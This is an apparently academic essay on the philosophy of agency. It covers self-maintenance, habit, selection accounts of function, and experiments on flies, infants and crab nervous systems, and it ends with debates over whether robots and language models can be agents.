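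These cases refute the claim that all goals come from the body's survival, but not the weaker claim that survival gives an organism some of its goals, since a hunger striker's body still needs food. Some theorists of autonomy accept the weaker claim. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, report that cognitive abilities can threaten an organism's self-maintenance, and that some of their colleagues therefore treat habits and social patterns as separate sources of purpose.

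Ellis tries to explain such goals by widening the list of needs. According to Dempsey, he distinguishes three kinds:

- Homeostatic needs concern the body's internal balance, such as its need for water.
- Boundary-protecting needs concern keeping the organism intact against its surroundings.
- Extropic needs are a drive towards higher-energy activity. Ellis defines extropy as the tendency to reach homeostasis at a relatively high level of energy.

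Ellis uses the third kind to explain why a runner keeps going despite exhaustion. Fatigue, thirst and breathlessness all make the runner want to stop, but the runner also has an interest in finishing the race. He also thinks emotions differ according to which kind of need something helps or frustrates, and he applies the theory to love and the arts.

Extropy fills a gap in the theory. An organism that wanted only balance and safety would do best to find a quiet place and stay there. Extropic needs would explain why animals leave a comfortable pattern for a more demanding one, and would therefore account for Ellis's claim that self-organising systems change their patterns as well as continue them.

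But a drive towards higher-energy activity cannot motivate a hunger strike, which leaves the striker with less and less energy. A forest fire also moves to higher-energy activity as it spreads, so such a move is not by itself a goal. There is also a danger of explaining every demanding pursuit by an extropic need and then citing the pursuit as evidence of the need. Ellis can partly avoid this circularity by pointing to his evidence that animals find exploration and play rewarding in themselves.

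### Habits that keep themselves going

A habit can maintain itself even when it doesn't benefit the body. Suppose someone goes for a walk every evening if the strength of the habit is at least 5. Each walk adds 2 to the strength, and 2 fades overnight. A habit that starts at 6 stays at 6 as long as the person walks every evening. But if a storm prevents one walk, the strength falls to 4, the person stays in the next evening too, and the habit dies out. The habit persists because the person keeps acting on it, just as a cell persists because its chemistry keeps running.

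Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) develop this idea with a computer model in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. They object that psychologists have reduced habit to the probability that a stimulus will trigger a response. In their view, a habit is a self-maintaining pattern of behaviour that other habits can influence. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes habits as a source of norms that do not come from metabolism, because what a person perceives and does tends to preserve the habits they already have. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* uses the same idea to control a robot.

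This explains how a smoker can have a persistent goal that harms their body. It might also cover the painter, whose working life consists largely of habits that support one another. It is less useful for someone who sacrifices their life on a sudden impulse or goes on hunger strike for the first time. A defender could say that these people are preserving a larger pattern, such as loyalty to a cause, but by that standard almost any behaviour preserves some pattern.

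The more serious problem is determining whose goal a habit provides. When a smoker who is trying to stop lights a cigarette, the behaviour succeeds by the standard of the habit but fails by the standards of the smoker's lungs and the decision to stop. The idea of self-maintenance does not give any of these standards priority. Most people would say the decision best represents what the smoker wants, but it may be the weakest and shortest-lived of the three patterns.

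Biologists have another explanation for some kinds of self-sacrifice. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection can favour helping a relative when

rb > c

where r measures how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative's reproduction and c is the cost to the helper's. If an animal dies to save three full siblings, each with the same reproductive prospects as itself, then r is ½, b is 3 and c is 1. Because 1.5 is greater than 1, genes that promote such behaviour can spread. Biologists call success measured in this way inclusive fitness.

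The rule explains why a worker bee stings an intruder and dies, but it cannot easily explain why a person would go on hunger strike for strangers. It also changes the theory, because if the sting gets its purpose from its effects on genes that relatives share, that purpose does not come from the bee's self-maintenance.

### Purpose from a history of selection

Many philosophers of biology think that a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. On his account, hearts are for pumping blood because pumping explains why animals have hearts.

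Wright's definition is too broad, like the argument from self-maintenance. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a leaking hose whose gas knocks out the person who would have repaired it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. Very roughly, she takes a heart's function to be whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why organisms kept producing hearts. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function, and neither does an ordinary candle flame.

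Millikan's theory also explains failure well. A heart that has never been able to pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that did. This case is awkward for Mossio and Bich because they identify functions with constraints that take part in closure, and a heart that cannot pump does not help to maintain anything. They could say that the rest of the body still depends on something to pump, and that the heart fails to fill that role. But they would then need a rule that assigns the role to the heart and not to, say, a hospital machine.

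Mossio and Bich repeat the common charge that selection theories make purpose epiphenomenal, meaning that it plays no part in what the organism does now. A cell that a chemist had just assembled could behave exactly like one with a long ancestry, yet on a selection theory it would have no functions. They add that natural selection requires organisms that already survive and reproduce, so organisms must maintain themselves before selection can start.

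Defenders of selection theories can accept both points about causes. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also behave identically, but only one of them is money. And selection requires that things survive, which is a physical fact, not that they ought to survive. Mark Bedau has suggested that some crystals could reproduce, vary and pass on their variations. If so, crystals can undergo selection, and selection theories also face the problem that some inanimate things seem to acquire purposes.

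A history of selection explains what a defective heart is supposed to do, while self-maintenance explains why a stopped heart is bad for this animal now. Selection is the weaker basis for saying that the animal has a goal of its own. As Mossio and Bich point out, a purpose that depends on many generations seems to belong to the lineage rather than to the individual animal that runs from a predator or looks for food.

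### Reading human purposes into nature

Maturana and Varela originally accepted that living things produce themselves but denied that they have goals. They wrote that purposes belong to the way observers describe a system. Varela changed his mind near the end of his life, and a 2002 article he wrote with Andreas Weber argued that organisms have purposes of their own. It drew on Hans Jonas, who connected metabolism with freedom and need. Many enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, have followed Varela.

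Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that this turn to Jonas is anthropomorphic, because it reads human purposes into nature. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a published reply, defends Varela's approach. It argues that enactivists try to give a rigorous scientific justification for their claims about purpose, and that they pay too little attention to human experience, not too much. Gambarotto and Mossio answer the general charge of anthropomorphism similarly, saying that closure of constraints provides a purpose without any appeal to intentions, mysterious forces or causes that work backwards in time.

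These replies succeed for some of the words enactivists use. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of the bacterium's metabolism, and this is as objective as a key fitting one lock and not another. A bacterium can need sugar in the sense that it will die without it, and we can find that out without imagining what it is like to be a bacterium.

The charge is harder to answer when enactivists go further and claim, in Gambarotto and Mossio's summary, that "Precariousness begets need, and need begets concern." A flame is precarious too, since it goes out without oxygen, but it does not follow that it is concerned about oxygen. Closure makes a bacterium much more complicated than a flame, but enactivists have not explained why that complexity should produce concern. Even theorists of autonomy disagree about such language. García-Valdecasas reports that Alvaro Moreno and Mossio regard terms such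 as "significance" and "valence" as anthropomorphic and out of place in science. Someone who agrees with them can still say that a bacterium succeeds or fails at staying alive, but needs a separate argument to say that the outcome matters to it.

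## What experiments on animals and nervous systems show

It is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether an outcome matters to a bacterium, but other claims in the dispute are easier to test. If all behaviour needs a stimulus to set it off, an animal in unchanging surroundings should have nothing to respond to. If a pattern of activity can outlast the parts that carry it, biologists should be able to find nervous systems that do the same job with different components.

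### Flies in a white drum

Fruit flies make sharp turns as they fly. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tested whether these turns need a trigger by removing everything they could think of that might provide one. They glued each fly by its head and thorax to a hook inside a white drum that was evenly lit from behind. The fly could beat its wings, but it stayed in place and its movements did not change what it saw. A meter measured the force with which it twisted to the left or right.

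Thirteen flies flew like this for half an hour each. Every fly in the analysis produced at least 300 short bursts of twisting force, which correspond to sharp turns in free flight. Two other groups of 13 flies could rotate the drum by twisting. One group saw a single black stripe on the wall, and the other saw an even pattern of dashes.

These turns are a problem for the elicitation claim, that the present stimulus sets off the behaviour. A defender can answer that the fly's brain is an input-output device and that random noise in it caused the turns. Maye and colleagues call this the robot hypothesis. They tested it by comparing the intervals between turns with those that several kinds of random process would produce.

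In the simplest kind of random process, a Poisson process, a turn is equally likely at every moment. The flies had too many long gaps between turns to fit this. In a Cox process the likelihood drifts at random, which produces enough long gaps. To test whether the order of the gaps also mattered, Maye and colleagues calculated a number that depends on the order and worked out how likely they were to get the same number after shuffling the gaps. This was unlikely for the flies, but they could not rule it out for the Cox process. So the timing of a fly's turn seems to depend on the timing of earlier turns. A cascade of random processes, each setting the rate of the next, matched the flies more closely, but its connections between distant gaps were still too weak.

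The researchers then fitted mathematical models to part of each record and used them to predict the rest. Nonlinear models predicted better than linear ones, though only slightly when the researchers used just the gaps between turns. Predictions from the full record of twisting force were much more accurate. The researchers concluded that a small number of nonlinear processes in the fly's brain generate the turns, and that noise contributes less.

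This is good evidence against the kinds of noise they tested, but they did not have a working model of the mechanism. When they adjusted a computer simulation until its output looked like a fly's, the statistical sign of nonlinearity disappeared, and adjusting it to restore that sign made the output stop looking like a fly's.

*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applies different measures to the same experiment and also describes the flies' behaviour as low in randomness. That supports the analysis, but it is not a repetition with new flies. A better reason for caution is that a white drum is nothing like a fly's normal surroundings. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, developed a method for separating turns with external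 causes from turns with internal ones. In their freely flying flies, a single feature of what the fly saw was enough to explain 93% of its decisions to turn. Flies can therefore turn without a trigger, but when there is something to see, it may account for most of their turns. (Dewey would have added that what a fly sees depends on where it has just flown.)

Maye and colleagues go further and claim that even flies have "genuine spontaneity". They accept that the processes behind the turns are largely deterministic, but argue that nobody could predict their results exactly, because tiny differences at the start grow so quickly. A simple rule behaves in this way:

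s(t+1) = 4s(t)(1 − s(t))

The rule takes no input. After ten steps, a starting state of 0.300 leads to about 0.04, while 0.301 leads to about 0.62, yet each state determines the next. The rule satisfies the total-state claim, that behaviour depends on the input and the system's inner condition, but nobody would say that it acts. The flies count against the elicitation claim, but their turns could still be determined by the state of their brains.

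To count as actions, the turns would also have to serve some purpose. Maye and colleagues suggest two. The turns may help a fly search, since the mixture of short and long gaps between them resembles an efficient way of looking for things that are rare and scattered. Varied movement may also help an animal learn which of the changes it senses are under its control. Both are plausible, but the experiment could not test them because the white drum contained nothing for a fly to find or control.

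### Babies who find that they can move a mobile

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought he had seen this kind of discovery in his son Laurent, not quite three months old. Piaget tied a string from the baby's right arm to a rattle. The first shake frightened Laurent, but after the second or third he swung his right arm regularly and kept the left almost still. About thirty years later, Carolyn Rovee and a colleague ran a similar experiment with babies of three to four months, tying a ribbon from the ankle to a mobile above the crib. Within minutes the babies were kicking three or four times as often as control infants, who saw and heard the same things but did not cause them.

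Psychologists usually treat this as conditioning, with the mobile's movement as the reward. Kelso, in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* (2016), argues that it shows how a baby first becomes aware of itself as an agent. On his account, the ribbon joins the baby and the mobile into one system with positive feedback. A chance kick moves the mobile, the movement excites the baby, and the baby kicks more. The central equation of his model is

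dδ/dt = ay² − kδ

where δ is the drive behind the baby's kicking, y is the movement of the mobile, a is how strongly that movement excites the baby, and k is how quickly the excitement fades. If a is low, the drive hardly grows. Above a critical value, each increase in kicking moves the mobile more, which increases the drive again, until fading balances it. Kelso identifies this sudden change with the moment when the baby realises that it is making the mobile move.

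However, the equation describes excitement and movement, and has no term for realising anything. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker starts to squeal in much the same way once the volume passes a critical level. Even in Kelso's view, the sudden change is not enough for agency. He says that a robot running his model would not be an agent, because it would not be alive and would have no experiences.

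Kelso also admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had recorded how the mobile moved in these experiments. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) later did so in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, using infrared cameras to track the feet of 16 babies and the mobile 100 times a second. At first the mobile was still. An experimenter then set it moving regardless of what the baby was doing. Next, for up to six minutes, ribbons connected one of the baby's feet to a sensor, and larger leg movements made a motor turn the mobile faster. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons, and the mobile stayed still.

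The babies moved 34% less when the experimenter operated the mobile, and some froze. This is the clearest result in the study, and it counts against the elicitation claim, because the babies should have moved more if the sight of a moving mobile set off kicking. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the mobile's movement rewards kicking, since a pigeon that pecks for food also stops pecking while it eats.

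Two other results are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation between the movements of the connected foot and the mobile rose from 0.24 when the experimenter moved the mobile to 0.73 when the baby did. But the apparatus turned leg movements into turns of the mobile, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed, whether or not the baby had noticed anything. Sloan and colleagues also report that the connected foot moved 6.42 metres in the first minute and 10.12 metres in each baby's most active minute. Choosing the most active minute exaggerates the increase. In six rolls of a die, for example, the first roll averages 3.5 and the highest averages about 5.6, even though the odds are the same on every roll.

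The final phase avoids this problem. After the experimenters detached the ribbons, the foot still moved 10.30 metres a minute. Sloan and colleagues think that the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get the response back. They may be right, but a theory of reward also predicts continued movement, since a trained pigeon keeps raising its head for a while after the food stops. Some of the extra movement could also be restlessness, because every baby went through the phases in the same order.

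The case for sudden discovery comes mainly from individual babies. One boy nearly doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after the experimenters attached the ribbons, following a lull of about 25 seconds. Before the change, he had alternated between moving for about three seconds and freezing for about three and a half. Sloan and colleagues rightly point out that the pauses were as informative as the kicks, because a baby who never stopped moving could not tell whether something else was moving the mobile. One girl, by contrast, was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

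Sloan and colleagues describe the boy's change as a phase transition, like the start of convection in a heated liquid. Physical systems usually fluctuate more as they approach such a point, but the boy's movements fluctuated less, which the researchers explain as growing certainty. Some other babies' movements followed the usual pattern. If either pattern can count as a phase transition, the measurements do little to test the idea. Fujihira and Taga, who present their own model of the task in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (2023), say it remains unclear how infants organise such actions.

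A safer, more modest conclusion is that how much the infants kicked depended on whether their own kicks moved the mobile, since Rovee's control infants saw it move just as much. This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The conclusion holds whether or not the change in kicking was sudden, and whether or not conditioning produced it.

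### One rhythm from many circuits

The studies of flies and babies provide evidence about triggers, but Ellis and Newton's argument also requires that one pattern can have many possible substrata. The best evidence for that comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of nerve cells that drives muscles in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Three sets of cells fire one after another in a repeating cycle called the pyloric rhythm. The rhythm can continue for days after biologists remove this part of the nervous system from the animal and put it in a dish.

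Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of the circuit with three model cells and seven connections. They used five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the connections could have any of five strengths, and the other three could have any of six. Trying every combination gave

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits.

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20%, produced bursts of activity in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters, comparing 15 features such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. On all 15, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the normal range for lobsters. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of their seven connections could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real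 animals.

Hundreds of thousands of different circuits can produce the same rhythm, although nearly 98% of the possible circuits cannot. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that in real animals, many of the properties that matter to the circuit differ between individuals by a factor of two to six. Crabs' rhythms withstand large changes in temperature and acidity, but under extreme conditions they break down differently from one crab to another, which exposes the differences between their circuits.

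Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to find out how real ones are built. The simulations also don't show that all parts of a circuit are equally replaceable. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 modelling study, finds that the rhythm survives changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the cells themselves.

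In terms of the R, P and BC argument, the rhythm is R and each circuit is a possible P. But each of the 20 million circuits was fixed, and none changed into another when something went wrong. The simulations therefore support multiple realisability, but Ellis accepts that this is not enough. He also needs a case in which a system loses one way of producing its pattern and finds another.

Experiments on the loss of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how readily nerve cells fire, seemed to provide one. Other parts of the nervous system release these chemicals into the ganglion through a single nerve. Several groups reported that the rhythm stopped when they cut or blocked this nerve, then returned over several days. The likely explanation was that the cells had changed their own properties to make up for the lost chemicals. If so, the neuromodulators were a background condition, and the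 ganglion had adapted to work without them.

Hamood, Haddad and colleagues tested this in many more crabs for *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs* (2015). Within half an hour of the nerve being cut, the average rate in 115 preparations fell from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles a second, but the rhythm stopped completely in only nine. They then recorded 19 preparations continuously for several days after the cut, and as a group these did not recover. Even the fastest five-hour stretch from each was about as slow as the rhythm had been half an hour after the cut.

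Hamood and colleagues also found a possible reason for the earlier reports. In their first experiments, they replaced the salt solution around the ganglion once a day, which sped up the rhythm for several hours. A researcher who recorded only occasionally could mistake this for recovery, though Hamood and colleagues could not tell whether it had affected any of the earlier results.

The new results do not rule out recovery altogether. The earlier work included other species, and too few of the crabs' rhythms stopped to give much evidence about whether a stopped rhythm would return. Short bursts of faster activity became more common over the days, which suggests that the cells were still adjusting. But this supports Ellis and Newton much less than a rhythm that reliably stops and comes back would.

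Even a full recovery of the rhythm might result from each cell regulating only its own activity. Suppose a cell's activity is its excitability multiplied by the amount of neuromodulator it receives, and its excitability slowly rises whenever its activity is below 10. A cell with an excitability of 5 that receives 2 units has an activity of 10. If an experimenter halves the supply, the cell's activity drops to 5, and its excitability then climbs to 10, which brings its activity back to 10. If every cell did this, the rhythm might return even though no cell responded to the rhythm as a whole.

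Prinz and colleagues asked whether such local rules are enough to keep a whole circuit working. If not, they suggested, something may monitor the circuit's performance, such as feedback from the stomach muscles. Such monitoring would be closer to a pattern that controls its own conditions. A 2026 study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, takes up the same question. One set of its model circuits had very similar rhythms, yet seven of the 15 adjustable properties varied over more than 94% of their allowed range. This again shows how different the parts can be, though the set was too small for the researchers to work out how the properties depended on one another.

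### What people miss when they are not looking for it

Ellis cites work on inattentional blindness by the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock as evidence that motivation comes before perception. In their standard experiment, people look at a cross that appears briefly on a screen and judge which of its arms is longer. After a few trials, an extra shape appears with the cross. When the experimenter asks whether they saw anything else, many say no, although the shape was in plain view.

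Ellis cites such experiments as evidence that people must pay attention to something to be conscious of it, and the experiments support this. They do not test his further claim that people's needs direct their attention, because the participants attended to the cross on the experimenter's instructions. The participants may have had some motive for cooperating, but it did not vary, so the results cannot show what effect it had. On this evidence, attention is selective, but something other than people's needs could determine what they attend to.

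Ellis also points out that light from an object often produces activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain without making the person conscious of the object. In blindsight, for example, people respond to things they say they cannot see. Activity in those areas is therefore not enough for conscious sight, but it may still help cause it, just as striking a match helps cause fire even though a struck match will not light without oxygen.

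Ellis also says that a stimulus arouses the thalamus only if it seems likely to matter to the organism. But then the brain must already have processed the stimulus enough to tell whether it might matter, even if the needs that guide this sorting, such as hunger, were there before the stimulus.

A better test would vary people's needs while keeping the instructions the same. Experimenters could ask hungry people and people who have just eaten to judge the same crosses, with a picture of either food or a tool as the unexpected object. If hungry people noticed the food more often but not the tool, this would be evidence that needs affect what people see. To show that a search for food had begun before the picture appeared, the experimenters would also have to record brain activity just before it. A behaviourist could accept either result by counting hours without food among the conditions that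 control behaviour, as Skinner did with hours without water.

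## Arguments over whether artificial agents can act

Ellis and Newton say that a robot designed to replace its own worn-out parts only reacts, but such a robot seems to meet their formal condition for acting. Suppose the robot has two arms, and whenever one fails, the other replaces it with a spare. The robot's continued working is the pattern R, and each arm, old or new, is a substratum that can carry it. The robot needs a working arm, and it restores this background condition itself.

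The repairs make a large difference to how long the robot lasts. Suppose each arm has a 1% chance of failing on any day, independently of the other, and the robot stops for good only if both fail on the same day. It then survives 1,000 days with a probability of

(1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Without repairs, the chance that even one arm still worked after 1,000 days would be less than one in ten thousand. The two arms also satisfy the simple definition of closure of constraints, because each depends on the other for its upkeep.

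Someone who thinks the robot only reacts might say that people imposed its organisation from outside, that nothing is at stake for it, or that it feels no motivation. Ellis and Newton mainly make the first objection in the passage that Hanna quotes. But the three objections apply to different things. A bacterium assembled by a chemist would owe its organisation to somebody else, but it would still have something at stake, because it would die without food. An ordinary bacterium has just as much at stake, and few people think it feels anything.

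### Goals that come from outside

Engineers gave the robot its goal of staying in repair, but behaviour can be action even when its goal comes from outside. Many of animals' goals come from natural selection, and many of people's come from parents and teachers. If an outside origin turned behaviour into reaction, much of what animals and people do would be reaction too. A woman whose parents made her practise the piano may still play at forty because she wants to, and her playing is an action even though it began as their idea.

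A critic can answer that engineers build robots for a purpose, while evolution has no intentions. But the engineer's past intention does not change what the robot can do now. Theorists of autonomy cannot rely on this difference either, because they hold that a cell assembled in a laboratory has the same norms as a natural one. History does matter in selection theories, but robots that copied themselves with variations could have the right kind of history too.

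Ellis and Newton also say that something outside the robot regulates it. That would be true if an engineer operated it by remote control and decided when to change an arm. If the robot detects and fixes the fault without the engineer, the regulation takes place inside the robot. It still follows rules that somebody else wrote, so the objection is again about the origin of the rules.

### Motivation that someone feels

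Ellis has a better reason for excluding the robot. Ellis and Maruszewski describe Newton's view that human understanding differs from a machine's knowledge because people feel motivated to act on their surroundings. A machine could replace Chinese words with English ones without understanding either language.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook so well that his written answers seem to come from a Chinese speaker. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) warn against trusting intuitions about this case when the scale is very different. They estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs about 350 trillion arithmetical operations to summarise a short essay. A person who took ten seconds over each operation and worked 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years. This is a reason to doubt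 that imagining the man in the room can settle whether the model understands the essay, although it does not show that the model does.

Ellis argues that even a very complex computer could perform all its calculations without being conscious. But a sceptic can say the same about nerve cells, because even a complete account of how they affect one another would not explain why anyone feels anything. Ellis thinks emotion and self-organisation solve this problem for living things. If they do, he needs to explain why the same kind of organisation could not produce feeling in a machine.

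If purpose required felt motivation, Ellis would also have to exclude the unconscious heartbeat, which he counts as purposeful. Feeling may distinguish a deliberate wink from anything the robot does, but it cannot explain why the heartbeat would be purposeful and the robot's repairs would not.

### Organisms and algorithms

The biological case against artificial systems being agents concerns what they are made to do and whether they make themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues from three differences between organisms and algorithms that no algorithm is an agent, even when it controls a robot.

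Organisms differ from algorithms in that they manufacture themselves, through the closure of constraints that theorists of autonomy describe. Jaeger holds that an organism's primary goal is therefore to keep going, and that nobody had to give it this goal. People supply an algorithm's instructions, objective, data and computer. Even a language model that learns from unlabelled text completes phrases only because its makers chose that task. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always works on behalf of a real agent and is a tool, like a more complicated hammer.

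Jaeger also contrasts how software and bodies work. Computer designers separate software from hardware as far as possible, so that one machine can run many programs. The model for this is Alan Turing's imaginary machine, in which a reading head moves along a tape, following rules that can also be written on the tape. A cell reads its genes too, but the enzymes that do the reading are products of those genes. The genes also do not specify every step, since proteins fold by physical processes in conditions that the whole cell maintains. An ordinary program does not build the processor it runs on, and putting it in a robot does not change this, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

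The remaining difference is in the problems that organisms and algorithms face. Jaeger borrows "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, someone has already defined every problem and every possible move, as in chess. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they must work out what is relevant before they can solve anything. A bacterium does this in a simple way when it distinguishes food from poison.

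These differences are real, but they support Jaeger's conclusion less firmly than he suggests. He accepts that natural selection often produces goal-directed behaviour and that a bacterium may find food through simple evolved mechanisms. So being shaped from outside is compatible with agency, and his case depends on self-manufacture. It therefore relies on the disputed inference from "this activity keeps the organism going" to "keeping going is the organism's goal".

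Jaeger also has to explain goals that do not serve survival. He attributes most self-sacrifice to inclusive fitness and treats human suicide as a curious exception. But a hunger striker who fasts for strangers is acting, and the goal does not come from self-manufacture. Jaeger could reply that only a self-manufacturing being can acquire such goals. He would then need to show that machines cannot acquire goals some other way, and the fact that they do not manufacture themselves would not be enough to show this.

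### Simulations and machines

Jaeger admits that computers can simulate self-production. In the mathematician John von Neumann's cellular automata, patterns on a grid build copies of themselves, and some later systems can rewrite their own rules. He thinks such simulations must leave out part of what organisms can do, but he cites other people's mathematical arguments for this without explaining them.

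Simulating a process is often different from carrying it out. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and no real cell bursts when a simulated one does. But a robot that drives to a socket when its battery is low is not simulating anything, because electricity enters the battery, and the robot stops if the battery runs out first. Jaeger's comparison between organisms and algorithms obscures this. An algorithm written on paper does nothing, but neither does a written copy of a genome, so the fair comparison is between an organism and a running machine.

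Jaeger also argues that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting how it performs, whereas an organism has to work continually to stay in existence. This describes a feeding, growing bacterium well, but a dry seed can sit almost inactive for years, and doctors can freeze an embryo and thaw it later. An organism can still act after being stored, so the fact that a machine can be stored does not show that it never acts.

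The robot with two arms still differs greatly from a cell, because it fits parts that a factory made, whereas a cell makes its own. But organisms also depend on some ready-made components. People, for example, cannot make vitamin C and have to get it from food. If self-manufacture is what makes a system an agent, the robot does a little of it and a cell does much more. Jaeger treats agency as something a system has or lacks, so he needs to say how much self-manufacture is enough.

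### Uses that nobody can list

Another argument, made by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, is that organisms can improvise new uses for things and algorithms cannot. A screwdriver is made to turn screws, but a person can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody can list every use in advance, because the uses depend on what people want and what else is available.

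One use of an object also does not follow from another. An engine block can be a paperweight because it is heavy, but this does not imply that its corners would crack a coconut. Roli and colleagues consider a planning program that has been given the paperweight use. It could derive the other use only if someone had also given it three more facts: that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare such a program to a box of Lego. The bricks allow a huge number of combinations, but only of kinds that the maker foresaw, whereas a child with scissors and sticky tape can join pieces in ways the maker never planned.

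This is a fair criticism of programs that describe objects by their uses. But a program could store the block's shape, weight and hardness and calculate what happens when it hits something, even if its programmers had never thought of coconuts. More generally, a program can handle cases that nobody has listed. A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can form 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nobody could list them all, yet a few lines of code can count the black squares in any of them.

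Roli and colleagues would reply that none of these pictures is truly new, because they are all combinations of squares that a programmer defined. A sceptic can say something similar about people, since every new idea is presumably a new pattern of activity in nerve cells. The examples of screwdrivers and coconuts show that people are inventive, but not that their inventiveness is more than combination.

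A robot might also discover by accident that an engine block can crack coconuts, if one fell on a coconut and split it. To benefit, the robot would have to treat an open coconut as something worth having. Roli and colleagues say that algorithms are limited fundamentally because they cannot want anything. Their argument about improvisation therefore depends on their view that only self-maintaining organisms have goals, so it cannot independently support that view.

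They also claim that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its own organisation. One reply in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, an informal forum discussion, is that a language model has such a history in the numbers it learned during training and in the text it is currently working on. The reply is correct about the claim as stated, because two copies of a program with different memories can respond differently to the same input. The output therefore depends on the internal state s(t) as well as the input x(t). Organisms differ in that their history also rebuilds their bodies, which is again a point about self-manufacture.

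Jaeger lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence and says that algorithms can deal properly with only three of them: reasoning, problem-solving and learning. He thinks they cannot use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know. Barandiaran and Almendros describe evidence that makes the claim about common sense harder to believe. The Winograd schema challenge tested common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. By 2023, researchers had declared the test obsolete because machines could pass it. Jaeger could reply that the machines only mimic common sense, but his claim would then be about what produces their performance, and no further test of performance could confirm or refute it.

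### Whether living processes are computable

Hanna makes a stronger claim than Ellis and Newton. He defines a mechanical process as one that a Turing machine could compute, and proposes that living and mental processes are not mechanical, although mathematics can still describe them. If he is right, the self-repairing robot differs from an organism because a program governs the robot, and no program could produce what the organism does.

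Turing proved that some problems are incomputable. The best-known is determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could always answer this correctly, someone could write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

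Hanna mentions related results about logic and arithmetic alongside his claim about life. These results show that no single procedure can answer every question of a certain kind, but not that any physical process in a cell is incomputable. Hanna offers his claim about life as his own view, without a proof. Incomputability also does not follow from the fact that living things are nonlinear. The rule s(t+1) = 4s(t)(1 − s(t)) is nonlinear, but a computer starting from 0.3 can calculate the next states exactly as 0.84, 0.5376 and so on.

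Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a similar view in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that this is impossible in practice with present mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. The same distinction applies to Hanna's argument, since a cell may be far too complicated for any computer that people will ever build and still be computable.

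Even a proof that organisms are incomputable would not explain why they act. Every possible program can be numbered, but there are too many infinite sequences of heads and tails to number, so a fair coin tossed forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program generates. Nobody thinks the coin acts. If an engineer connected the coin to the self-repairing robot and used it to settle some of the robot's choices, the robot's behaviour would be incomputable, but the case for calling it an agent would be no stronger.

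### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran, who helped to formulate the 2009 conditions, has applied them to language models. He and Lola Almendros first explain how engineers train such a model. The model begins with random settings, so it may rate "purple" as the most likely word to follow "Elephants don't play" when the training text has "chess". An algorithm then adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for a vast number of examples. In later stages, people or other models rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely. The settings then stay fixed while people use the model.

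Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that such a model is not an autonomous agent. It lacks individuality, because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It lacks normativity, because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It is only partly the source of its activity, because a user's prompt starts and steers the interaction.

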